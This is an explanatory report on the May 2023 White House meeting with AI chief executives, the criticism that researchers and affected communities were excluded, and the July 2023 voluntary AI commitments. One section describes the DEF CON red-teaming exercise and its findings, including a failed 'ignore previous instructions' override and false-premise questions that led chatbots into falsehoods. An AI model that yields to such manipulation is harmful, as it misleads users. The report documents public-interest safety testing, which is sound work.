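# The May 4, 2023 White House meeting with AI chief executives and the objection that others were left out

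## What happened at the White House on May 4, 2023?

On May 4, 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence. McCabe's New York Times report, *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*, called it the first White House gathering of major AI chief executives since the release of ChatGPT. The meeting produced little in writing, but the guest list caused an argument. Researchers who study the harms of AI complained that the government had asked the companies causing the problems how to solve them, while leaving out independent experts and affected communities. This complaint is the exclusion objection discussed in this report. Judging it requires knowing who attended, what they discussed and what came of it.

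### Background

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose, in November 2022. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Data & Society, 2025) traces the surge of public attention to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) to that release. Other large technology companies then rushed to put chatbots into their own products, as McCabe reported, and venture capitalists invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups.

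Alarm also spread quickly. In March 2023, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks*, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The week of the meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, resigned from Google to speak openly about the dangers. The day before the meeting, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, warned in the New York Times that AI could entrench the biggest technology companies and give scammers a powerful tool.

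Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety had been working on such concerns for years. Ethics research deals mainly with the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation, while safety research deals mainly with preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with more capable systems.

The administration had already published two nonbinding documents on AI. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles for protecting people from harm by automated systems. These include protecting people's data, shielding them from discriminatory outcomes and making clear why a system acted as it did. Fortune noted in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address* (2023) that the Blueprint had no enforcement actions attached;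 its purpose was to prompt the government to act. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system.

### The meeting

The invitation came from Arati Prabhakar, director of the science and technology office. In the text that Axios published in *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023), she proposed that the two sides talk candidly about the dangers each saw in "current and near-term AI development". The letter also included President Biden's expectation that companies "must make sure their products are safe" before releasing them, which Reuters quoted in *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023).

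The administration showed most clearly what it meant by risk in a call with reporters the evening before the meeting. According to the White House transcript, a senior official listed safety and security (from self-driving cars to cyberattacks), bias in housing and hiring decisions, real-time surveillance, deepfakes that erode trust in democracy, and job losses from automation. Most of these are central topics in AI ethics research. The official mentioned more powerful future systems only briefly, saying that dealing with present harms would lay the basis for handling those systems. One reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given Silicon Valley's record with social media. Without saying yes or no, the official replied that many of the companies had spoken about their responsibilities and that the White House wanted to discuss how they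 would fulfil those pledges.

The conversation began at 11:45 the next morning in the Roosevelt Room. Reuters, in *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* (2023), gave its length as two hours; McCabe wrote "more than an hour". Harris led it, and Biden dropped by. The official readout, which the White House released that afternoon, lists ten officials, Harris included:

- Kamala Harris, Vice President
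- Gina Raimondo, Secretary of Commerce
- Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy
- Jeff Zients, White House chief of staff
- Bruce Reed, deputy chief of staff
- Mike Donilon, senior adviser to the President
- Jake Sullivan, national security adviser
- Susan Rice, domestic policy adviser
- Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council
- Stuart Delery, White House counsel

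The only guests listed were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Their companies were also less separate than they look, since Microsoft was backing OpenAI and Google was backing Anthropic.

The White House kept the press out. Kane wrote the *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023* for the other print reporters and, just before one o'clock, passed on the participant list and the news of Biden's visit from a White House notice. So everything the public knows about the discussion comes from people who took part in it or worked for them.

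According to the readout, the discussion covered three areas. The first was the need for companies to be more transparent about their systems with policymakers, the public and others. OpenAI and some of its competitors had been secretive about the data behind their models, which made it harder to explain why a chatbot gave biased or false answers or to tell whether a company had used copyrighted work without permission. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doubted that OpenAI could produce an account of its training data detailed enough to be useful. "From what I know of tech culture, that just isn't done," she told O'Brien and Boak for *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (2023).

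The next area was evaluation, or ways to check that a system is safe, secure and effective. The last was security against malicious actors and attacks. The government was already offering the companies help with this from its own cybersecurity experts.

The officials and executives agreed that safeguards needed more work, and the executives committed to "continue engaging with the Administration". The readout includes no deadline and no measure that any company agreed to carry out. Firmer promises came only in July, when seven companies made a set of voluntary commitments.

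### Three remarks

In the best-known remark of the day, Biden told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," in a video that the White House posted and the Associated Press quoted. Biden then said he hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed to protect society", according to the fuller version in Agence France-Presse's *White House says tech giants have 'moral' duty on AI*. Taken literally, this was a request for policy advice from the firms that the policy would bind, and it understandably grated on people who had spent years studying the question. It may also have been a host's politeness during a short visit. The administration already had some guidance of its own, and at the same meeting officials asked the companies to act in line with the Blueprint and the NIST framework.

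Harris recounted in the *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023) that she had told the executives that the private sector has an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety and security of its products, and that every company must comply with existing laws. A week earlier, four federal enforcement agencies had jointly promised to use their existing powers over consumer protection, lending, employment and civil rights against harms from AI. Harris also said the administration was open to new regulation and legislation, but Agence France-Presse wrote that Biden had little chance of getting stricter technology laws through a divided Congress.

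On the way out, reporters asked Altman whether the companies agreed with one another about regulation. "We're surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen," he said, according to Reuters, but he did not say what needed to happen. Quoted without the question, the remark looks like stronger evidence of a deal between industry and government than it is.

### Why these four companies

Nobody from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, attended. An official explained to CNN that the White House wanted companies "currently leading in the space", above all those with consumer products. This explanation is the nearest thing to a published selection rule. Mollman, who quoted the remark in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited to its A.I* (2023), found Meta's omission glaring. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just called AI the company's largest single investment,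 and its chief technology officer said Meta had been investing in the field for more than a decade. But Meta did not expect to commercialise its generative AI until later that year.

The rule fits OpenAI, Microsoft and Google well. It fits Anthropic less well, because few consumers had heard of the company in May 2023, and its inclusion suggests that officials also cared about who was building the most advanced models. Either way, they chose guests by their position in the market, which was sensible if the aim was to press the companies whose products were reaching the public. But no independent researcher or community group could have qualified, however much they knew, because they had no product.

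### What the administration announced that morning

Hours before the executives arrived, the White House announced three measures in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). Officials had briefed reporters on all three the night before, so the meeting in the Roosevelt Room could not have shaped them.

One announcement was that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, would spend $140 million on seven new National AI Research Institutes, bringing the total to 25. The institutes are collaborations between universities, federal agencies, companies and others, and the new ones would work on subjects including climate, agriculture, energy, public health, education and cybersecurity.

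The White House also announced that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend and operate, would publish draft guidance that summer on how agencies develop, buy and use AI. Anyone could comment on the draft before it became final, and the White House named advocates and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as civil rights groups and unions) among those it wanted to hear from. This gave people who weren't invited to the Roosevelt Room a real chance to contribute, though to a policy about the government's AI and not the companies'.

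The third measure involved the public more directly, through a test of AI models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention held in Las Vegas each August. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had agreed to let thousands of people red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought this was a novel way to look for risks, but probably less thorough than a prolonged audit. Frase told the Associated Press that talented testers could get the work done "in one kind of big burst".

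### What the DEF CON test found

The testing lasted two and a half days. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release on Business Wire, reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers. The developers included Meta, which had not attended the May meeting, and the Canadian company Cohere. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many as possible of 21 challenges, which the organisers had built around the Blueprint's five principles. One challenge was to make a model describe some group of people as less valuable than others, and another was to make it assert that an invented sea or mountain range exists. Judges then scored the attempts.

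The event drew a very different crowd from the Roosevelt Room meeting. The organisers sponsored community college students, and Black Tech Street, a group from the historic Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents. Mislove, a White House official, described the event in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) and concluded that outside testers can find bias, discrimination and privacy problems as well as security flaws, and that companies need people of different backgrounds to test their systems continuously.

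The detailed results, released in April 2024, showed that participants had got a model to break its rules or reveal sensitive information in 2,702 conversations, or 15.5% of the total, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). Participants easily got chatbots to state falsehoods, especially bad arithmetic and made-up geography, but found it much harder to get them to excuse human rights abuses, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, an old hackers' trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked far better. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one contestant asked how its position as the world's biggest affected the world economy, the chatbot discussed the country's large reserves of high-quality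 ore.

The organisers were worried that ordinary users can lead a model to agree with a mistake without meaning to, because people talk to chatbots conversationally and volunteer their opinions. More reassuringly, the models did not radicalise users who fed them aggressive material. They mostly matched the user's tone, and in a few cases calmed things down.

The public could learn from the exercise how chatbots of 2023 tended to fail, but not whether Google's was safer than OpenAI's. The organisers' report, whose summary OODA Loop reproduces in *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), did not label the answers by company. Comparison was harder still because some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. The exercise was also less separate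 from industry than the White House had suggested in May, when it praised testing "independent of government or the companies". The companies helped to design the challenges, alongside the White House and civil society groups, and staff of Google and Cohere were among the report's authors, though the authors said they had done the analysis independently.

On the press call in May, a reporter had asked whether the test would be a one-off snapshot, and the official called it a first step. A second event took place at DEF CON in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes it as less flashy and more procedural, with participants practising how to report flaws in a single model. When testing happens may matter more than whether it is repeated. The MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI* notes that Data & Society and its research partner, the AI Risk and Vulnerability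 Alliance, concluded that red-teaming can do more good while a system is still in development, whereas the visitors to Las Vegas were testing models that the companies had already built.

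## Who objected to the guest list, and how did the White House answer?

The best-known objections came from researchers on Twitter. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained that the president was seeking help from the men who had caused the problems and fired people for talking about them. Elizabeth Renieris, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, responded to Biden's hope that the executives could "educate" the government about protecting society by saying they were the wrong people to ask. Brandeis Marshall, a data scientist, called for a counter-meeting with researchers who study the harms of AI.

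The objection to the guest list combines three claims: the executives had a conflict of interest, they lacked knowledge that ethics researchers and affected people have, and whoever attends first sets the agenda. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, so each needs a separate test.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru's remark about firing came from experience. In 2020, when she co-led Google's ethical AI team, she and colleagues including Margaret Mitchell wrote a paper on large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. According to Rappler, they argued that the text used to train these models gives too much weight to dominant viewpoints and contains biases that could hurt marginalised groups. Such models were central to Google's business. MIT Technology Review (2020) described a long disagreement over whether the paper could be published, which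 ended with Gebru's departure on December 2.

Gebru and Google disagree about how she left. She says Google fired her after she sent colleagues an email questioning its commitment to diversity (Kahn, 2020). Google says she left voluntarily, and that it accepted her resignation instead of meeting the conditions she had set for staying. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against what they called her dismissal. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, seemed to promise an investigation, but Gebru said "I just don't have faith in it" in VentureBeat's *Timnit Gebru* interview.

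Pichai was one of the four guests in May 2023, and his invitation understandably caused resentment. By either account, Google had resisted publication of a paper about the risks of its own technology. That is a fair reason to doubt that its chief executive would volunteer those risks to the government, though it is only one dispute at one of the four companies.

### What organisations said

Organisations took a milder line than the researchers. On the day of the meeting, Robert Weissman, president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called the announcements "a useful step forward" in the group's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step*. He thought the policy was too weak but did not criticise the guest list. He wanted Congress to make the principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights enforceable and to halt new generative AI releases until it passed robust rules.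 He argued that the companies knew the dangers but were in an arms race in which each believed it could not slow down.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wanted stronger action, according to the Associated Press report that KOIN carried. He thought the next couple of months would decide whether the United States led on AI rules or let other countries lead, as it had on privacy.

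More than 60 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and several unions, later signed a letter to three senior officials. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights published it as *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*. The signers praised the May announcements and also asked for binding rules for the government's own AI and discussions that "center impacted communities". They wanted a bigger part in the process but did not accuse the White House of shutting them out.

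Free Press, a group that campaigns on media and technology policy, came closest to making an organisation's objection. On May 8 it released an *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023) from 16 women and non-binary experts, including Gebru and Safiya Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*. The signers said that they were still marginalised when policymakers consulted people about the risks of technology, but they mainly criticised the press coverage of Geoffrey Hinton, who had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existential" than his own. They replied that the danger is already existential for refugees who lose the right to asylum, or people whom a biased system cuts off from financial services.

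The letter does not mention the White House meeting. The accompanying press release, *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), mentions it only to say that it had taken place the week before. No organisation seems to have publicly criticised the guest list itself in May. Advocacy groups may have had little to gain by attacking the invitations of an administration they wanted things from, or perhaps many held back because they were already talking to it. The objection began as the view of a few prominent researchers, although many organisations shared their concern about present harms.

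### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

The executives had a conflict of interest, since strict rules would cost their companies money or delay their products. De Vynck and Lima reported in *Biden meets with tech company critics on AI* that the companies were lobbying in Washington and abroad, and were suggesting possible regulation while stressing that they must be free to keep developing the technology. Critics suspected them of trying to head off strict controls or to shape the rules for their own benefit. The arms race that Weissman pointed to makes the conflict worse, since even an executive who wants to be careful may feel unable to do so while competitors press on.

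But a conflict of interest is no reason to avoid meeting someone; a factory inspector has to talk to the factory's owner. Biden later said in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he and Harris had convened the chief executives in May "to underscore their responsibility". If that was the purpose, their financial interest was a reason to summon them. But Biden also asked them what protections society needs, and it would have been sensible to put that question to someone without a financial interest too. Renieris's criticism therefore applies strongly to Biden's request for advice, but much less to the rest of the meeting.

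Some critics of industry influence go further and speak of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry's influence leads policy to serve it at the public's expense. Proving capture requires evidence that a policy favours the companies over the public and that their influence produced it. A meeting proves neither, since officials may ignore what they hear or adopt a company's proposal on its merits. In May 2023 there was hardly any outcome to examine, because that day's announcements predated the meeting.

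The Los Angeles Times article *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* (2023) reports that on June 19, the day before Biden met a group of technology critics, he attended a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board. People with a stake in AI companies could therefore reach the president in ways that a warehouse worker could not, but this does not show that he changed any policy for them.

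Research on AI companies' influence gives the worry some support. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture might happen in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, and 13 mentioned advocacy. The experts were mostly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. These are expert judgements about the industry in general, so they cannot establish what effect the Roosevelt Room meeting had. They do suggest that the policy options officials took seriously afterwards are better evidence of capture than who met the president.

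### What the executives did not know

The claim about knowledge holds up well for harms that people encounter at work or when they apply for something. Ylonda Sherrod, who had worked at AT&T for 17 years, described the company's AI tools to federal officials that May, according to *AT&T Mobility worker discusses impact of AI with White House staff*, an account by her union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Sherrod said the tools, which were supposed to help with customers' concerns, usually did the opposite and made the job more stressful, and that the workers using them were in effect training their own replacements. An executive who sells such a tool may hear much more from the manager who bought it than from the workers who have to use it all day.

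Officials already had such problems on their list of risks, but they could learn from Sherrod how a particular tool fails, which they would need to know to write an effective rule.

The executives also knew things that Public Citizen and other outsiders could not have told Harris, such as what data their companies had used to train their models and what they planned to release next. So the argument from knowledge supports inviting more people, but not leaving the executives out. It also supports sometimes having both groups meet together, because a researcher such as Mitchell is better placed than most White House staff to notice when a chief executive gives a vague answer about training data and to ask again.

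### Who set the agenda

The claim that the companies reached the White House first is wrong if taken literally. On May 1, three days before the meeting, Mulligan and Yang announced in *Hearing from the American People* (2023) that the science and technology office would ask the public how employers use automated tools to monitor and manage workers. The Blueprint had come out even earlier. Most of the risks that officials listed for reporters the night before the meeting were ones the ethics researchers had raised.

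The companies may have had more influence on the choice of remedy. Fortune (2023) reported that by June 20 senior officials were meeting two or three times a week to prepare federal action on AI, and that the administration wanted commitments from private companies to deal with the risks. Only a company can offer such a commitment, and it puts the company at the centre of the discussion in a way that a new law would not. Public Citizen had asked for a law and a moratorium. But the timing does not prove that the executives steered officials towards voluntary promises. A divided Congress had already made legislation unlikely, and the administration might well have chosen the same approach even if it had never met Altman.

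Some advocates thought the excitement over chatbots was drawing attention away from older problems. In July, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warned Harris that the focus on generative AI, or on the long-term risks of highly capable models, could distract from the ways AI was already affecting Americans (CDT, 2023). The May guest list fits this worry, because a company that sold software for screening tenants or job applicants would not have qualified.

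### The administration's replies

No official seems to have answered Gebru, Renieris or Marshall directly. The closest thing to a reply came before their criticism, on the press call the evening before the meeting. After McCabe asked whether the meeting was the first of its kind, an official said the administration was in "constant contact" with nonprofits and academic experts as well as companies, and needed "all those different perspectives", according to the White House transcript. When another reporter asked about people who work on intellectual property, the official said the administration was talking to them too.

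In its official readout of the CEO meeting, the White House (2023) also described the meeting as part of a broader effort to engage with advocates, researchers, civil rights organisations and others. Eight weeks later officials used almost the same sentence about a meeting with unions, so it was probably standard text. Neither the official on the call nor the readout named anyone the administration had consulted, so the claim is hard to check. The later consultations are better evidence because the White House published the names for most of them.

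### The consultations of May to July

The White House held four sessions with people outside the big AI companies in the ten weeks after the May meeting.

| Date in 2023 | Guests | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | Four AI chief executives | Harris and nine others, including the chief of staff and the national security adviser; Biden dropped by |
| May 23 or 25 | Workers from call centres, trucking, warehousing, health care and gig work | Staff from White House offices and federal agencies |
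| June 20 | Eight researchers, advocates and educators | Biden and Prabhakar, with California's governor, Gavin Newsom |
| June 30 | Eleven union representatives | Prabhakar and five less senior officials |
| July 12 | Ten civil rights, labour and consumer leaders | Harris, Prabhakar and other senior advisers |

The White House dated the first session May 23 in *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023), while the CWA dated it May 25. Sherrod spoke at this session, and drivers, warehouse workers and home health aides joined her and raised concerns about safety, privacy, fair pay, union organising and accommodations for disabled workers. The officials listening included staff of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, and of the National Labor Relations Board, which protects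 the right to organise. These officials were arguably more useful to a worker with a complaint about an employer's software than the national security adviser would have been.

Also on May 23, the science and technology office invited the public to comment on what the national priorities for AI should be, including how to reduce its risks and protect people's rights. The companies' representatives had returned the week before for a briefing by national security experts on cyber threats to AI systems.

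On June 20 Biden met eight guests at a hotel in San Francisco. CNN described the purpose as getting "a non-industry perspective", in a passage that the White House reprinted in *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023). The White House press pool (2023) listed them:

- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, known for criticising social media companies
- Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group
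- Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford
- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI
- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI
- Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Berkeley
- Sal Khan of Khan Academy, which offers free lessons online

Newspapers presented this as a meeting with critics of technology, which describes the first three guests better than the last two. Of the guests, Buolamwini did the work closest to Gebru's. Before the meeting, she said she wanted to discuss harms to people seeking mortgages, housing or medical treatment and to people under surveillance at work, as Democracy Now! reported. At the meeting, she raised the use of facial recognition and other biometrics in policing, schools and health care, according to TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*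 profile.

Reich told reporters that Biden had been "very engaged", but the meeting does not seem to have covered policy in detail. Tristan Harris said in an interview that KALW (2023) aired that the group had discussed the issues without focusing on specific regulatory proposals. He added that he was having deeper conversations about such proposals with the science and technology office and others in the administration. His account supports the official's claim of regular contact, at least for one well-connected critic. It also suggests that attending a presidential meeting is a poor measure of influence, for executives as well as their opponents.

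The union session on June 30 covered more of working life than any other session. Representatives came from teachers' unions, the Teamsters, the United Auto Workers, and the unions of Hollywood's actors, writers and stage crews, among others. They told officials that the tools employers use to track the pace and quality of work had often introduced errors and raised stress, according to the White House (2023). Creative workers feared losing control of their voices and likenesses. Some unions also saw benefits, describing tools that ease the physical strain of repetitive or dangerous tasks. The unions asked to help decide how employers use AI.

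Vice President Harris's meeting on July 12 came closest to the one critics had wanted in May. The guests included Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) gives their examples: older people whom scammers target with AI, women who miss out on job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skip breaks because an automated system tracks them.

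Givens asked for a single policy for all federal use of AI, based on the Blueprint, and new rules requiring organisations that receive federal money to show that their AI does not discriminate. She also proposed a task force to help agencies enforce existing law against companies. Givens said in CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* that the White House did not immediately respond when guests raised police use of AI.

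These sessions answer much of the objection. Within ten weeks, the president and the vice president had each met with people who study or represent those harmed by AI. Biden, who had only dropped in on the executives' meeting, gave the San Francisco group its own meeting. Still, Gebru, Renieris and Marshall are on none of the three published guest lists, and the workers and unions met less senior officials than the executives had.

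Separate meetings also have advantages. The CWA noted that many workers are afraid to speak out in case their employers retaliate, and that Sherrod felt able to because her union contract protected her from dismissal without cause. Having a technology executive in the room would hardly have made the others more willing to speak. Separate meetings offered less benefit to researchers, many of whom were used to arguing with these companies in public. Without them in the room, officials had to judge the companies' assurances with no independent expert there to question them. By the time Biden heard from the critics in June, his staff were already seeking commitments from the companies.

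## What did the companies promise in July 2023, and did they keep their word?

On July 21, 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. Officials chose voluntary commitments partly because they feared that regulation would be too slow. Work on the commitments was under way by June 9, about five weeks after the May meeting and 11 days before Biden met with critics in San Francisco. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told the podcast Pod Save America that day that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023).

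### Who wrote the text

Officials and companies worked on the text together, but the public record does not show who drafted which promise. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who had attended the May meeting, led AI policy across the government, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. Former president Barack Obama also seems to have helped prepare the companies to accept testing of their models before release. TheBlaze reported that aides to Obama and Biden had told NBC News this. Neither side seems to have published a draft, so outsiders can't tell whether the executives weakened a promise or the officials got more than the companies had first offered.

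The White House was more open about who else it had consulted. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the official fact sheet, lists 20 governments consulted on the commitments, including Australia, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It describes Harris's meeting with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders only as a chance "to discuss risks related to AI". It also states that the companies had asked for the cybersecurity meeting that followed the one in May.

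This is some of the best evidence for the objection that others were left out, because the White House had reason to publicize any help civil rights groups gave with the text, and it claimed none. Staff may still have discussed the commitments informally with some of these groups, since at least one critic, Tristan Harris, was talking to officials about specific proposals.

### The eight commitments

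The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models for risks that include weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and discrimination
2. share information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments
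3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell that AI made a picture or recording
6. publish reports on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, safety tests and effects on fairness
7. prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy
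8. build advanced AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies joined on September 12, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

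The promises covered less than the list suggests. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The pledges to test models and report on them therefore covered none of the chatbots people were using that day. It is also unclear whether the frontier stays where it was in July 2023 or moves with each release. If it moves, the testing pledge would not cover a new model slightly weaker than a rival's best.

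The version for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets the threshold at each company's own most advanced model. This change was sensible because a smaller developer might never build a model more powerful than GPT-4 and so would have promised very little. But neither version covers the older or simpler software that an employer might use to rank job applicants.

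### No inspector and no penalty

The White House created no body to check on the companies and set no deadlines. In an interview with NPR, the US public radio network, Zients promised to "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments but said legislation was necessary, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). On outside testing, O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the companies had accepted some third-party oversight without specifying who would audit them.

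*How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023), by two analysts at the think tank New America, identifies a gap that bears directly on the objection to the guest list. Under the second commitment, companies would work with civil society and academics on safety standards "as appropriate", which let the companies decide when to do so. The commitments on public trust did not provide for such consultation at all. Morar and Trivedi wanted advocates and academics to help write the standards and help decide what should happen to a company that fell short. That would have given outsiders continuing influence, which matters more than attending a single meeting.

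Other groups supported the commitments as a start. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, applauded the administration's leadership and called independent testing and watermarks important first steps. In the group's *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), she also said the commitments could not replace legislation and urged the government to use existing law against election disinformation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, similarly asked for enforceable rules in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

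Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation defended the voluntary approach in a statement published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. They argued that governments can write and revise voluntary commitments much faster than laws, which is valuable when the technology changes quickly. They also thought working with industry experts would allow oversight without hindering innovation. They wanted the administration to steer its allies away from rules they considered heavy-handed, such as the European Union's proposed AI Act.

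The commitments did come quickly, only 11 weeks after the May meeting. But that speed matters less when the testing promises apply only to future models and nobody is responsible for checking them.

### What the critics' concerns became

**Discrimination** comes up in three of the commitments, under which the companies would test for it, report on it and research it. No company promised to hold back a product that discriminates. The White House fact sheet described a stronger commitment than the text it summarised, to release AI that "mitigates" bias and privacy dangers. The text commits the companies to research and to general efforts such as "empowering trust and safety teams".

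Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought more research was beside the point. In comments the institute published, she said that plenty of research on bias and privacy already existed but accountability was missing.

The companies also promised to research and advance **privacy**, without saying how. One concrete protection is that a watermark need not identify the user who made the content. The text places no limit on the personal data that companies collect to train their models, a problem Morar and Trivedi wanted a federal privacy law to address.

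**Workers** appear only in the last commitment, where companies agree to support training that helps students and workers "prosper from the benefits of AI". The commitments do not mention surveillance at work, job losses or giving workers a say in how employers use AI, although unions had asked officials for such a say three weeks earlier.

The July promises do not address competition. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms like such agreements because they can shape them to their own benefit while newcomers have no say. His concern seems to apply more strongly to licensing, which might come next. The July promises put no burden on a small start-up, which had not signed them and was unlikely to build a model more capable than the leading ones. A licence would be more of a barrier, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported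 a licensing regime for highly capable models on the day the promises were announced.

**Creators' rights** are missing too. The only intellectual property the text protects is the companies' own model weights. The watermarking pledge helps people recognise a model's output but does nothing for the artists whose work trained it. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who led a project to protect artists from AI imitation, doubted even the watermarks, because nobody had a robust way of making them. Deana Igelsrud of the Concept Art Association complained in Hyperallergic's *Artists Skeptical of US Agreements with AI Companies* that officials had left artists out of the conversation "entirely". That was too strong, since officials had met the unions of Hollywood's actors and writers on June 30. However, the unions' concerns about likeness and voice did not reach the text.

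The omissions suit the companies, but they may also have been unavoidable in a voluntary document. Google, Meta and OpenAI were already defending lawsuits over copyright or the misuse of personal information, and they were unlikely to volunteer to pay for training data even if an illustrator had joined the meeting.

Kak made both arguments. "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough," she said. She predicted that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would almost never commit to voluntarily, because they might affect their business models. If she was right, adding guests would have made little difference unless the kind of policy under discussion also changed. Civil rights leaders could have pressed for stronger wording on discrimination, but Google could still have refused to sign it.

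### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most thorough attempt to check whether the companies kept their word is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the eight commitments. For example, they divided the commitment on societal research into four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

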